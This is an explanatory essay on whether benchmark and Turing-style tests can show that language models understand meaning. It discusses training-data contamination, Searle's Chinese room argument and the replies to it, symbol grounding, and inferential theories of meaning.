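# Whether behavioural tests can show that language models understand meaning, and what training-data contamination does to such tests

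## What a language-understanding test is meant to show

Language-understanding tests are sets of questions or tasks that their designers believe a system can do well on only if it grasps what words mean. AI researchers have used them for decades to measure progress. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now match or beat people on many of them, and researchers disagree about what that shows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 survey of specialists in natural language processing, the field that builds programs to handle human language. About half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

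The disagreement is partly philosophical, about whether any number of right answers could amount to understanding, and partly practical. Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the internet, and the test questions and answers are often online too, so a model may have seen them in training. Keeping the questions secret would remove that practical worry but would not settle the philosophical question.

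### Language models and how they learn

A language model is a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a stretch of text. Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers begin with pretraining. They take a network whose numerical settings, called parameters, are random, and run an enormous body of text through it, today often trillions of tokens, from web pages, books, encyclopedias, scientific papers and program code. At each position in the text the network gives every possible next token a probability. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly, so that the token that really came next would have got a higher one. For a text of tokens u₁, u₂ and so on, the procedure seeks parameters Θ that make the sum

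Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

as large as possible, where P is the probability that the model gives to a token after seeing the k tokens before it. Nobody labels the text by hand, and nobody tells the network what a word means.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text fluently but is not yet very good at answering questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train the model further on a smaller collection of instructions with good replies, then on judgments about which of two replies is better, and, for mathematics and programming, on automatic checks of whether an answer is right. Commercial developers seldom publish the text they used at any of these stages, as van Duijn and colleagues note, so an outsider usually cannot check whether a certain question was in the training data.

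### Benchmarks and contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. One of the most widely used, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, from anatomy to world history. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of items the model gets right. Because a model's output can vary from one attempt to the next, researchers sometimes allow several attempts and count an item as solved if any attempt succeeds.

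Some benchmarks aim at understanding more directly than MMLU, which is largely a test of knowledge. In natural language inference, the model gets two sentences and has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. "There were beads of perspiration on his brow" implies "Sweat built up upon his face", to take an item from Ananya's article *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*. The thought behind such an item is that a system could hardly connect the two sentences without knowing that perspiration is sweat and that the brow is part of the face. Reading-comprehension items work with longer passages. Here is an invented one:

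> The Varga family lent a clock to the library in March. In June the library flooded, and the caretaker carried the clock across the street to the school. It was still there when the family asked for it back.
>
> Where was the clock when the family asked for it back? (a) the library (b) the school (c) the town hall (d) the Vargas' house

Training-data contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test items or material that reveals their answers. If the pretraining text included a web page with the clock passage, the question and the words "Answer: the school", a right answer doesn't show that the model can work out where the clock was. This can happen without anyone cheating, because benchmark designers publish their items online and developers collect training text there.

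### Why testers look at answers

All the tests described so far are behavioural, meaning that they judge a system only by its answers, not by how it produced them. The British mathematician Alan Turing made the classic case for judging machines this way in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He started with the question of whether machines can think, but rejected it in that form because settling it by the ordinary use of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. He replaced it with a game in which a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before.

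In Turing's test, typing hides voices and bodies, and questions can cover almost any field. His examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and an addition problem. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questioning. A language model reached that mark in a 2025 experiment.

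Before Turing, Descartes had proposed conversation as a way to tell machines from people, confident that no machine could reply sensibly to whatever one said to it. Turing added a reason to believe the result if a machine passed. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had demanded in 1949 that a machine write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it really felt. Turing replied that if the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, then the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. In practice, people judge by what others say and do, and grant one another the "polite convention that everyone thinks". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing held that a machine's ability to converse as we do is good grounds for supposing it intelligent, but not that a machine must have this ability to be intelligent.

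Behavioural tests appealed to researchers because they did not have to agree on a definition of thought before running an experiment, and they could put the same questions to any machine, whatever was inside it, and to people for comparison. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes how natural language processing has mostly taken the same approach, studying meaning through tasks that researchers believe require understanding.

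Benchmarks rely on behaviour, as Turing's game does, but they leave out the examiner's follow-up questions. Turing compared his game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks why a sonnet has "a summer's day" and not a spring day, and is told that a spring day wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and is told that nobody wants to be compared to one. Because each question depends on the last answer, it is hard to pass by reciting. Benchmark designers fix the questions beforehand and often publish them. They also require correct answers, whereas Turing's machine only has to resemble a person (the sum in his sample dialogue is wrong by a hundred).

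### Three senses of understanding

Turing wrote mainly about thinking. When people ask whether a language model understands meaning, they may be asking whether it uses language competently, whether its words refer to things, or whether it consciously grasps what is meant.

Competent use is the ability to handle expressions correctly in inference, paraphrase and application to new cases. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "semantic competence" instead of "understanding" because so few people agree on what understanding is. Following the philosopher Diego Marconi, they distinguish inferential from referential competence. Inferential competence covers relations between words, and includes giving definitions, finding synonyms, translating and drawing conclusions from premises. Referential competence connects words to the world, as when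 someone recognises a chair as a "chair" or brings a hammer when asked.

Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, offer a more directly testable definition, under which a model functionally understands a task if it performs at least as well as a human expert. By that standard, chess programs understand chess. A good enough test can then settle whether a model understands a task, but only that task, and only because the definition equates understanding with performance.

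Reference is a relation between a word and a thing, and it does not depend on the skill of whoever uses the word. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks do not refer to anyone. If a logic student called Luke texts the same sentence, he is wrong about Peano, because Gödel proved the result. Luke's word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, even though this false sentence is nearly all he has ever read about the man. On their account, Luke's word is linked to Peano through a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. The words of a language model trained on that community's texts may be linked to him in the same way. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved this; they argue against the view that a model's words cannot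 refer because its input is only text.

A person has conscious grasp of a sentence when it makes sense to them and they experience it making sense. Goldstein and Stanovsky define conscious understanding as functional understanding plus subjective experience. They test intuitions with an imaginary chatbot, Z, whose code and training data are open to inspection. Z passes every test anyone devises but seemingly experiences nothing. Readers who say Z understands take understanding to mean competent use of language, while those who disagree also require consciousness.

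The three do not always occur together. People often refer to things with words they have little competence in using. Many English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech, but when one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the remark is false. It could be false only if the speaker's word "beech" already meant beeches. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) applies the same distinction to language models. It grants that a model does not understand as a human speaker does, but denies that this settles whether the model's words refer.

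Understanding how words relate to each other and connecting them with the world are abilities that can separate. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems* (2023) gives the example of people who know something of the meaning of "aardvark" but could not point one out. There is also clinical evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* describes many patients with brain damage who have trouble naming what they see but whose grasp of relations between words is more or less intact. The opposite pattern is rarer, but one stroke patient failed every task that required inference and still named 23 of 25 common objects on sight. These cases concern naming things by sight, and it is less clear that they extend to connecting words with the world in general.

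The case for competent use without consciousness is weaker, since Z is a thought experiment. Someone who believes that consciousness contributes to understanding can reply that nothing could pass every test without it. Even so, the example explains much of the disagreement over language models. Two researchers may accept every test score and still disagree about whether a model understands, because one is asking about performance and the other about experience.

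### From a score to a conclusion

To get from a benchmark result to the claim that a model understands, one has to reason roughly as follows:

1. The model answers these items correctly.
2. So it would answer most items of the same kind correctly.
3. It does this by using what the words mean, and not by some other route.
4. So it understands.

The clock item can go wrong at each of these points, starting with the score. A blind guess picks the right answer, the school, one time in four. Ananya cites a study of 11 models in which changing the order of the options could affect performance. A model that picks the school when it is listed second but the library when the list is reversed has not answered the question in any useful sense. Scores can also understate a model's ability, since a base model may assign the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones but fail to give its answer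 in the required form. Van Duijn and colleagues connect such cases with a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a given occasion.

Even if a model consistently gives the right answer to this item, contamination may undermine the inference that it can answer others of the same kind. A tester could check by swapping the two buildings, so that the family lends the clock to the school and the caretaker carries it to the library. A model that has stored the published answer may still choose the school, which is now wrong. In that case, its correct answer to the original item did not predict how it would do on the changed passage.

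A model could also answer many new passages correctly without using their meaning. In the clock passage, the right answer is the last place mentioned. If the people who wrote the benchmark often ended their stories that way, a program that always picked the last place would do well on items it had never seen, including the version with the buildings swapped. To detect this, the tester needs a different change, such as having the caretaker carry the clock "to the school, which stands opposite the library". The last place mentioned is now the library, but the clock is still at the school. That change would not expose a model that had stored the answer "the school". Each change rules out only one of these two explanations, so a tester has to know which one is in question before choosing a design. Researchers say a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure.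 The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted by Ananya, has pointed out that a model can beat people on a benchmark named after an ability without being better than them at the ability itself.

Suppose the model can follow the clock through any retelling, summarise the story, translate it and handle follow-up questions. That is strong evidence of competent use, at least for stories of this kind. It does not show whether the model's word "clock" refers to clocks. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, that depends on the history of the word and on the model's place in a community of speakers, and a reading passage can test neither. More passages will not show whether the model experiences anything either. Contamination is a defect of particular tests, and experimenters can measure it and partly repair it. But the objection that the philosopher John Searle raised in 1980 would apply even if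 every test item were new. He argued that a system could give every right answer by handling symbols according to their form alone, without understanding any of them.

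## Searle's argument that passing a test is not understanding

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) took as his example a kind of program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies the program as SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism. A script was a stored description of what usually happens in some setting, such as a restaurant, and the program used it to answer questions about things a story left out. In one of Searle's stories, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people answer that he didn't, and Schank's programs could answer questions of this sort much as people do.

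Some researchers concluded that such a machine literally understood the story, and that its program explained how people understand stories. Searle used the term "strong AI" for the general view behind these claims, that a computer with the right program really has a mind. He did not object to what he called "weak AI", which uses computers only as a tool for studying the mind.

### The room

Searle asks what it would be like to do the program's work himself. He imagines that he is locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and isn't confident that he could tell it from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. He then receives a second batch, with English rules for matching it to the first, and a third, with more English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes, which is what Searle means by "formal".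 He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story", the third "questions", the symbols he hands back "answers" and the English rules "a program".

Searle then adds a comparison with English, which shorter retellings tend to leave out. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those as any native speaker would. After a while he gets so good at following the instructions, and the programmers at writing them, that nobody could tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's either. A tester who saw only the answers would give both sets the same mark. Yet Searle knows what the English stories are about and has no idea what the Chinese ones are about. He argues that Schank's computer has nothing that he lacks in the Chinese case, so it doesn't understand its stories either.

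Searle's critics argued that understanding comes in degrees. He agreed, saying that he understood stories well in English, less well in French and even less well in German. But his argument needed only clear cases, and he thought his adding machine clearly understood nothing. He thought the same of computers, whatever program they ran. Van Duijn and colleagues object to his using Chinese, which has 1.3 billion native speakers, as the example of unintelligible writing. The argument would work as well with any language that the person in the room cannot read.

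### The argument and the wider claim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reconstructs the core of the argument roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The first premise covers *any* system, so one exception is enough to refute it, and Searle offered himself as that exception. He concluded only that running a program is not enough by itself to produce thought. He regarded brains as machines that think, and allowed that some other chemistry might also produce thought.

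In 1984, Searle argued more broadly that no program is enough to produce a mind. Programs are purely syntactic, he said, because they deal only with the form of symbols, while minds have semantics, because their thoughts are about things. He used the room to support his further premise that syntax is neither the same as semantics nor enough to produce it.

Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, argues that Searle's story shows at most that the man in the room lacks the mental states of a Chinese speaker. To conclude that "syntax is not sufficient for semantics", Searle needs a further premise linking the man's lack of those states to that general claim, and he treats this premise as a logical truth without arguing for it. Shaffer describes a possible world very like ours, except that meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of syntax, much as liquidity emerges from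 molecules. In that world the man may understand nothing simply because his rules are too poor, and Searle's story does not exclude such a world.

Shaffer is right that the further premise is not a logical truth. But Searle allows his opponent any program, so the rules can be as rich as Shaffer likes. If the man follows the richer rules and still understands nothing, anyone who thinks understanding emerges has to attribute it to something else in the room.

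David Chalmers attacked the wider claim with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. His point was that a running computer, unlike a program written on paper, is a physical thing with causes and effects. Searle's 1980 paper already contains an answer. The same program can run on water pipes or be carried out by an English speaker, so the program doesn't guarantee whatever a particular piece of hardware contributes.

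Several philosophers accept the narrow conclusion but reject the wider one. They hold that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but that the same computer might understand if it had a robot's cameras and limbs.

### Who would be doing the understanding

The most common response to Searle was the systems reply. According to this reply, the man, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols form a system that understands Chinese as a whole, even though the man does not.

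Searle answered by having the man memorise the rules and symbols, do all the working in his head and leave the room. The man now contains the whole system, yet he still has no idea which Chinese word means hamburger. Searle also considered whether the man might contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, and thought the two would not be remotely alike. The English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". Searle added that the only reason for crediting the Chinese subsystem with understanding was that it passed the Turing test, and whether passing is enough was the point in dispute.

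Jack Copeland, whose reply is among many collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks it makes little difference if the man memorises the rulebook. Parts of our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, but that doesn't mean we can solve them ourselves. Something in the man's head might likewise understand Chinese although he does not. The inference from part to whole looks even weaker when there are many parts. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that they have jointly translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Mickevich's hero concludes, as Searle would, that a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. Copeland says of a similar case that the players' failure to understand does not entail that the whole system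 doesn't understand.

That blocks Searle's inference, but it gives no reason to believe that the stadium understands Portuguese. Shaffer makes this complaint about the usual versions of the systems reply, which assume what they need to prove by holding that the room understands because its handling of symbols has the same structure as a Chinese speaker's. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues instead that the major replies dispute who or what in the room understands without defining understanding, so they give no way to measure it.

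David Cole developed a variant, the virtual mind reply, which considers questions beyond those about restaurants. If someone outside asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not give Searle's height or his breakfast, and they will not draw on his memories or beliefs. Cole concludes that if anyone understands these questions, it is someone other than Searle. He calls this a virtual mind, which the running program creates much as a games console creates a character. The same program might also answer questions in Korean, with different memories, while each answerer denies knowing the other's language. Two minds with conflicting beliefs could not both be identical with the man who runs the program. Ned Block similarly compares the man who has memorised the rules to a case of multiple personality. Tim Maudlin wrote that Searle had "done nothing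 to discount the possibility of simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities".

The physicist Roger Penrose imagines a room the size of India, with Indians carrying out the steps, and thinks it very implausible that their work would produce a disembodied understanding that had no effect on their own consciousness.

Cole's conclusion is also conditional, since it identifies only whose understanding it would be if there were any. Consistent answers about height and breakfast do not prove that there is, because a novelist can supply the same for a character. Still, the reply seriously weakens the three-line argument. A defender of strong AI can restate the first premise as the claim that running the program *creates* understanding, without claiming that whatever runs it understands. Searle's ignorance of Chinese is then no longer a counterexample. To restore the argument, he would have to show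 that nobody else in the room understands, but the thought experiment shows only that he does not.

Larry Hauser doubts even that report, arguing that a person may find it quite obvious that he understands nothing and still be wrong. Paul and Patricia Churchland agree that the room understands no Chinese but distrust the intuition as a guide to what computers in general can do. They compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet about, sees no light and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. Steven Pinker attributes both mistakes to speed, because the magnet moves too slowly to produce visible light and the man shuffles symbols too slowly for us to call the result understanding. Maudlin disagrees about speed, and he seems to have the stronger case. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

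### Other people

One objection to Searle is based on Turing's remark that we judge other people's minds by what they say and do. The objection is that a computer can in principle behave just as a Chinese speaker does, so anyone who credits the speaker with understanding should credit the computer too.

Searle thought this objection deserved only a short answer. He wrote that the problem is what he attributes to other people when he says they have cognitive states, not how he knows that they have them. He argued that it could not be just computation and its output, because the room has both without any understanding. This answer assumes that the thought experiment does show computation without understanding, so it will not persuade anyone who accepts the systems or virtual mind reply. It also does not explain how to tell who has whatever understanding requires beyond computation and output.

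Elsewhere in the paper, Searle discusses a robot that behaves exactly like a person and has a computer simulation of a human brain in its head. He agrees that we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit the robot with a mind if we knew nothing more about it. But we would change our view if we learned that a man inside was sorting meaningless symbols by rule. Searle says we assume that apes and dogs have mental states because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because we can see that their eyes, noses and skin are made of much the same stuff as ours. So he counts behaviour as evidence of a mind, but holds that knowing how the behaviour is produced can cancel that evidence.

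This works fairly well for dogs, but less well for creatures unlike us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the case of extraterrestrials who talk as we do but do not share our biology. Should we refuse to say that they understand us until we have scanned their brains? It also raises an objection from evolution. If some creatures understood and others only behaved as if they did, predators, mates and tribe members could not have told them apart, so natural selection could not have favoured the ones that understood. A defender of Searle can coherently answer that selection favoured the behaviour, and that brains happen to produce it by way of understanding, but this answer gives a tester nothing to look for.

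### Rules that nobody wrote

Schank's group wrote its scripts by hand, but nobody writes the rules that a language model follows, because training adjusts its parameters until it predicts text well. *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, an essay in the online newsletter Nonzero, argues that this difference defeats Searle's argument.

The essay asks the reader to plot animals on a graph by deadliness and speed. A rattlesnake might go at (8, 3), a tiger at (10, 10) and a scorpion at (5, 2). During training, a language model builds a similar map with thousands of dimensions, where each word's position is a long list of numbers called a vector. Words with related meanings end up close together: "shoe" is nearer to "boot" than either is to "tree". Searle's rulebook turned one string of symbols into another without such a map. According to Nonzero, a model that uses a map like this to produce its answers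 has, in some sense, semantics as well as syntax.

The essay also includes a reply Searle could make, which is that the map only relates words to one another and nothing in it connects "apple" with actual apples. The essay's answer is that many models now accept images, so a user can point a phone at an apple and the model will name it and suggest desserts. Searle had already responded to a version of this argument in 1980, when he said that the signals from a robot's camera would be just more symbols for the man to sort.

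Even without the camera, it isn't clear that the map exempts the model from Searle's argument. The model does arithmetic on vectors, which are lists of numbers. With enough paper and time, Searle could do the same arithmetic by hand without discovering that any of it had to do with tigers. Whatever formal principles a programmer chooses, he wrote, a person could follow them without understanding anything. For example, he considered a program that copies every firing of the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaced the program with a man opening and closing valves in a huge arrangement of water pipes, and found it absurd that the man and the pipes together should understand Chinese.

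Some philosophers accepted Searle's argument about Schank's program but rejected this one. Andy Clark agreed that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants, but thought Searle was wrong about networks, whose flexible inner structure is more like a brain's. The pipes example is also weaker than the original room, where Searle could report that he understood no Chinese. With the pipes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he relies on a feeling that waterworks do not understand things.

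The newsletter essay's main addition to the systems reply is to define understanding as processing information in broadly the way that human brains do when people have the experience of understanding. On that definition, the man's ignorance does not matter, and researchers can look for the relevant structure inside the model. Finding it is not enough, because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns, being able to read information from a model's internal states does not show that the model uses it. The change from symbols to vectors also does not settle how words connect with the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) finds that a similar problem arises for trained networks, though it argues that at least some of them have what is needed to solve it.

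Philosophers also argue about whether a model's words have meaning without relying on Searle's Chinese room. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that words need the right kind of intention behind them to have meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) compares five positions in the debate and defends a sixth. He holds that language models do have semantics, both inferential and referential.

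### What this means for tests

Suppose Searle is right, and someone translates the story of the Varga family's clock into Chinese and passes it into the room. Nobody has published the story or the question. The man applies his rules and returns the right answer, the school. He also answers correctly when the buildings are swapped, and he can handle follow-up questions, because Searle stipulates that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He would still pass if the items were harder, kept secret or newly written. *Capish, Comprehendes, Computes?* states that skill with syntax does not entail semantic understanding, even when it is enough to pass a test.

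*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* points out that the rulebook in Searle's Chinese room must contain methods for working answers out, because a Chinese interrogator could ask for 7,823 + 4,567 or the sum of any other two numbers. A right answer to one question therefore safely predicts right answers to others, unlike in a contaminated test, where the answers may have leaked. Searle still denies that the man in the room understands. If he is right, removing every contaminated item from a benchmark would bring it no closer to showing understanding in his sense.

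Even if Searle is wrong, perhaps because a running program can create a mind that understands Chinese, it does not follow that a program with a high benchmark score has done so. Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt, who believed that some existing programs did understand, granted that Searle had refuted the claim that any program that passes the Turing test must understand. But they thought his argument did not affect a second claim, that a computer can be programmed to meet our ordinary criteria for understanding. They defended this claim by examining how particular programs worked.

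Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, is another opponent of Searle who does not accept a pass without question. He has long argued that the right kind of syntactic structure can constitute understanding, and he sees no scientific reason why AI should not eventually succeed. He also thinks that how a system produces its answers is irrelevant to a judge who sees only the answers. But he thinks much depends on the judge. A "credulous" judge has a friendly conversation and accepts the system as intelligent, as most people do with chatbots, while an "incredulous" judge is an expert who probes for weaknesses using a list of requirements. Rapaport's own list has eighteen items, including keeping track of one's beliefs and revising them, having an organised model of the world, and caring about truth. He thinks language models already have some of these but lack many others, though he warns that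 their abilities change so fast that parts of the list may be out of date.

Rapaport and a follower of Searle could both decline to call the same model intelligent, but only Rapaport could change his mind after questioning it further, because he thinks there is no standard of intelligence independent of the judge's response. Searle thinks there is a fact about whether the system understands, and that no number of good answers can establish it.

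Follow-up questions are less helpful than Turing's oral examination suggests. Rapaport describes the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asking ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation about Vera T. Sós. It replied that Vera is a feminine name. The explanation is sensible, but it may just be more plausible text, unconnected to how ChatGPT chose the pronouns. Rapaport compares it to the stories that some split-brain patients make up to explain their own odd behaviour, and adds that everyone's explanations of what they do may be partly like this. Asking a model whether it understands is no more helpful. In a 2024 exchange reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT first said that it understood English words and then, when asked about Searle, agreed that his argument applied to it.

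How much Searle's argument should concern a benchmark designer depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Searle assumes that the man in the room produces competent written Chinese, so a designer who claims to measure only competent use can accept the whole argument. The man does not know what the symbols refer to, and he does not experience them as making sense. The 1980 paper focuses on the missing knowledge, but by 2010 Searle was saying that his conclusion was also about consciousness.

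Critics reply that if a system could use language as well as people do in every context and still not "really" understand it, as the thought experiment is meant to show, then real understanding would be undetectable and would make no difference to anything we use language for. Searle would presumably answer that the man in the room can detect it, since he knows which of the two sets of stories he understands.

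## What each theory of meaning would have a test look for

Searle argued that handling symbols by their form is not enough for understanding, but he said much less about what would be enough. Philosophers have several theories of what gives words their meaning, and these call for different evidence. Suppose a language model answers that the Vargases' clock was at the school. Someone who thinks meaning depends on contact with things will want to know whether anything connects the model's word "clock" with clocks. Someone who thinks it depends on inference will ask the model what else follows from the story. Someone who thinks it depends on a word's history will hardly care whether the answer was right.

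### Contact with the world

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked his readers to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, without knowing any other language. Each entry defines unfamiliar symbols using other unfamiliar symbols, so the learner never reaches the things the symbols are about. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He wanted to know how symbols inside a machine could mean something in their own right, whether or not the machine understood them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that this question was narrower than Searle's. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) makes a comparison with a book, whose symbols mean something only to its readers.

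*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises Harnad's proposed solution to the problem. In this account, the senses produce analogue copies of the shapes that objects project onto them, and the system reduces these copies to the features that distinguish each category. It can then attach a small stock of elementary symbols to those categories and build the rest of the language by combining them. A child who can recognise horses and stripes could learn "zebra" from a description. A tester who accepts this theory would put objects in front of the system and see whether it can sort and name them, which a model that takes in only text cannot attempt.

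Some of Searle's critics had already made a similar proposal, known as the robot reply. They suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it could see things and act on them. Searle answered that this conceded his main point, because it added causal contact with the world to the handling of symbols. He also answered that the camera's signals would be just more symbols to the man inside, but this works only if his original argument does.

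Bender and Koller (2020) applied Harnad's problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke. Understanding e means recovering i from it. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. A model that is trained only on text gets expressions without the intents, so they argue that it cannot learn how the two are related.

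They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and message each other through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and after a while it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that sort of thing. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, so it can't give A any useful help.

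Searle stipulated that his man would pass any test. Bender and Koller instead make a testable prediction, that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They tried the bear message on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" The prediction now looks weaker because by 2023, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* observed, language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. That paper therefore retells the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. The retelling keeps the intuition that the octopus's messages mean nothing, but it no longer includes a prediction that an experiment could confirm.

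One could defend the original claim by saying that actual models learn from more than form, as Bender and Koller allowed. Collections of program code, for instance, contain unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the outputs it should give. They accepted that a learner built to recognise and interpret such tests would have partial access to the code's meaning. Inference benchmarks that label one sentence as following from another may also go beyond form. These concessions make the argument easier to defend, but it then applies to fewer of the models people use.

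They also cite evidence from how children learn language. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants from English-speaking homes learned Mandarin sound distinctions from a person but not from television or radio. Machines might learn differently from children. The findings also support the importance of interaction more than that of images, since television has images too.

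Many current models learn from images, and some control robots. Bender and Koller proposed a test that such models can take, in which the tester shows a photograph and asks how many of the dogs in it are jumping. They argued that it would be unfair to expect an answer from a system that had never seen text and pictures together. A model trained on captioned pictures has seen them together, and if it counts the jumping dogs correctly, it meets at least part of Harnad's demand.

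*The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that this is not enough. Linking the word "dog" to an internal image of a dog connects one representation with another, but does not explain how the image comes to be about dogs. The paper imagines implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lives, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. Even with such rich sensory data, the network would be in the same position as a text model, because it too would be predicting the next item in a record of other people's interactions with the world.

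The paper instead requires that an internal state carry information about something, as smoke does about fire, and that evolution or learning have given the state the function of carrying it. Nerve cells in the visual cortex that detect edges meet both conditions, which is why it counts as a mistake when they fire and there is no edge. A model that learns only from text might meet them too if its developers then trained it with human feedback that rewards true statements, while a model trained on images might not. It seems odd that a fairly small final stage of training should determine whether a model's text has meaning, when base models already write sensible text without it. In any case, a tester who sees only a model's answers cannot find out what function training gave to an internal state.

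Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, treats grounding as a matter of degree. He imagines Papageno, who grows up in a bare room with unlimited books, newspapers, radio and telephone calls, but no pictures. A second Papageno also has television, all of which could be fake. A third perceives the world directly but cannot move, and a fourth has a working body. Text-only models are like the first, and Lyre credits them with indirect contact with the world, because people who see and touch things wrote the text. Models that control robots, such as Google's PaLM-E, have moved towards the fourth.

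Some experimental evidence supports indirect contact. In work that *The Vector Grounding Problem* reviews, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a few colour words with their RGB (red, green, blue) codes and asked for the codes of other colour words. GPT-3, which had learned only from text, did well. It also handled directions such as "left" and "north" in small text grids, even after the experimenters rotated the grids. So text can teach a model how colours and directions are arranged. But the experimenters supplied the first few links between words and codes, and the codes were themselves text.

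A test can also have "grounding" in its name without testing for it. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) presents models with written questions about an invented word, "kluben", to see whether they can construct a meaning for it. A good answer shows that a model can use a new word sensibly, but the answer connects the word only with other words, which was Harnad's complaint about the dictionary.

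### The web of inferences

Some theories hold that words get their meaning from their role, above all from what they allow people to infer. For example, someone who says that ants are insects has tacitly said that ants are animals. Lyre introduces these theories by comparing words to a bishop in chess. The bishop's meaning consists entirely in what the rules let it do, which is move diagonally, and it doesn't stand for anything outside the game.

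These theories are the most favourable to testers, and they also favour text-trained models, because text is full of inferences. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models can have meanings of this sort. To check, a tester would follow up the clock question. If the clock was at the school, was it still in the library? Did somebody move it? The rules for "and" are especially clear: two statements together imply their conjunction, and the conjunction implies each statement. If a model agrees that the library flooded and the school stayed dry, but denies that the library flooded, it is not using "and" to mean *and*. A single right answer is weak evidence, so the tester has to check whether many answers fit together.

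Even so, Lyre does not think performance alone settles the matter. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with hand-written rules of thumb and a massive search through possible moves. MuZero, a later program, learned the game by playing against itself, and Lyre thinks only MuZero has acquired the meaning of the pieces. A stricter inferentialist could reply that if two programs treated the bishop alike in every position, the bishop would have the same meaning for both.

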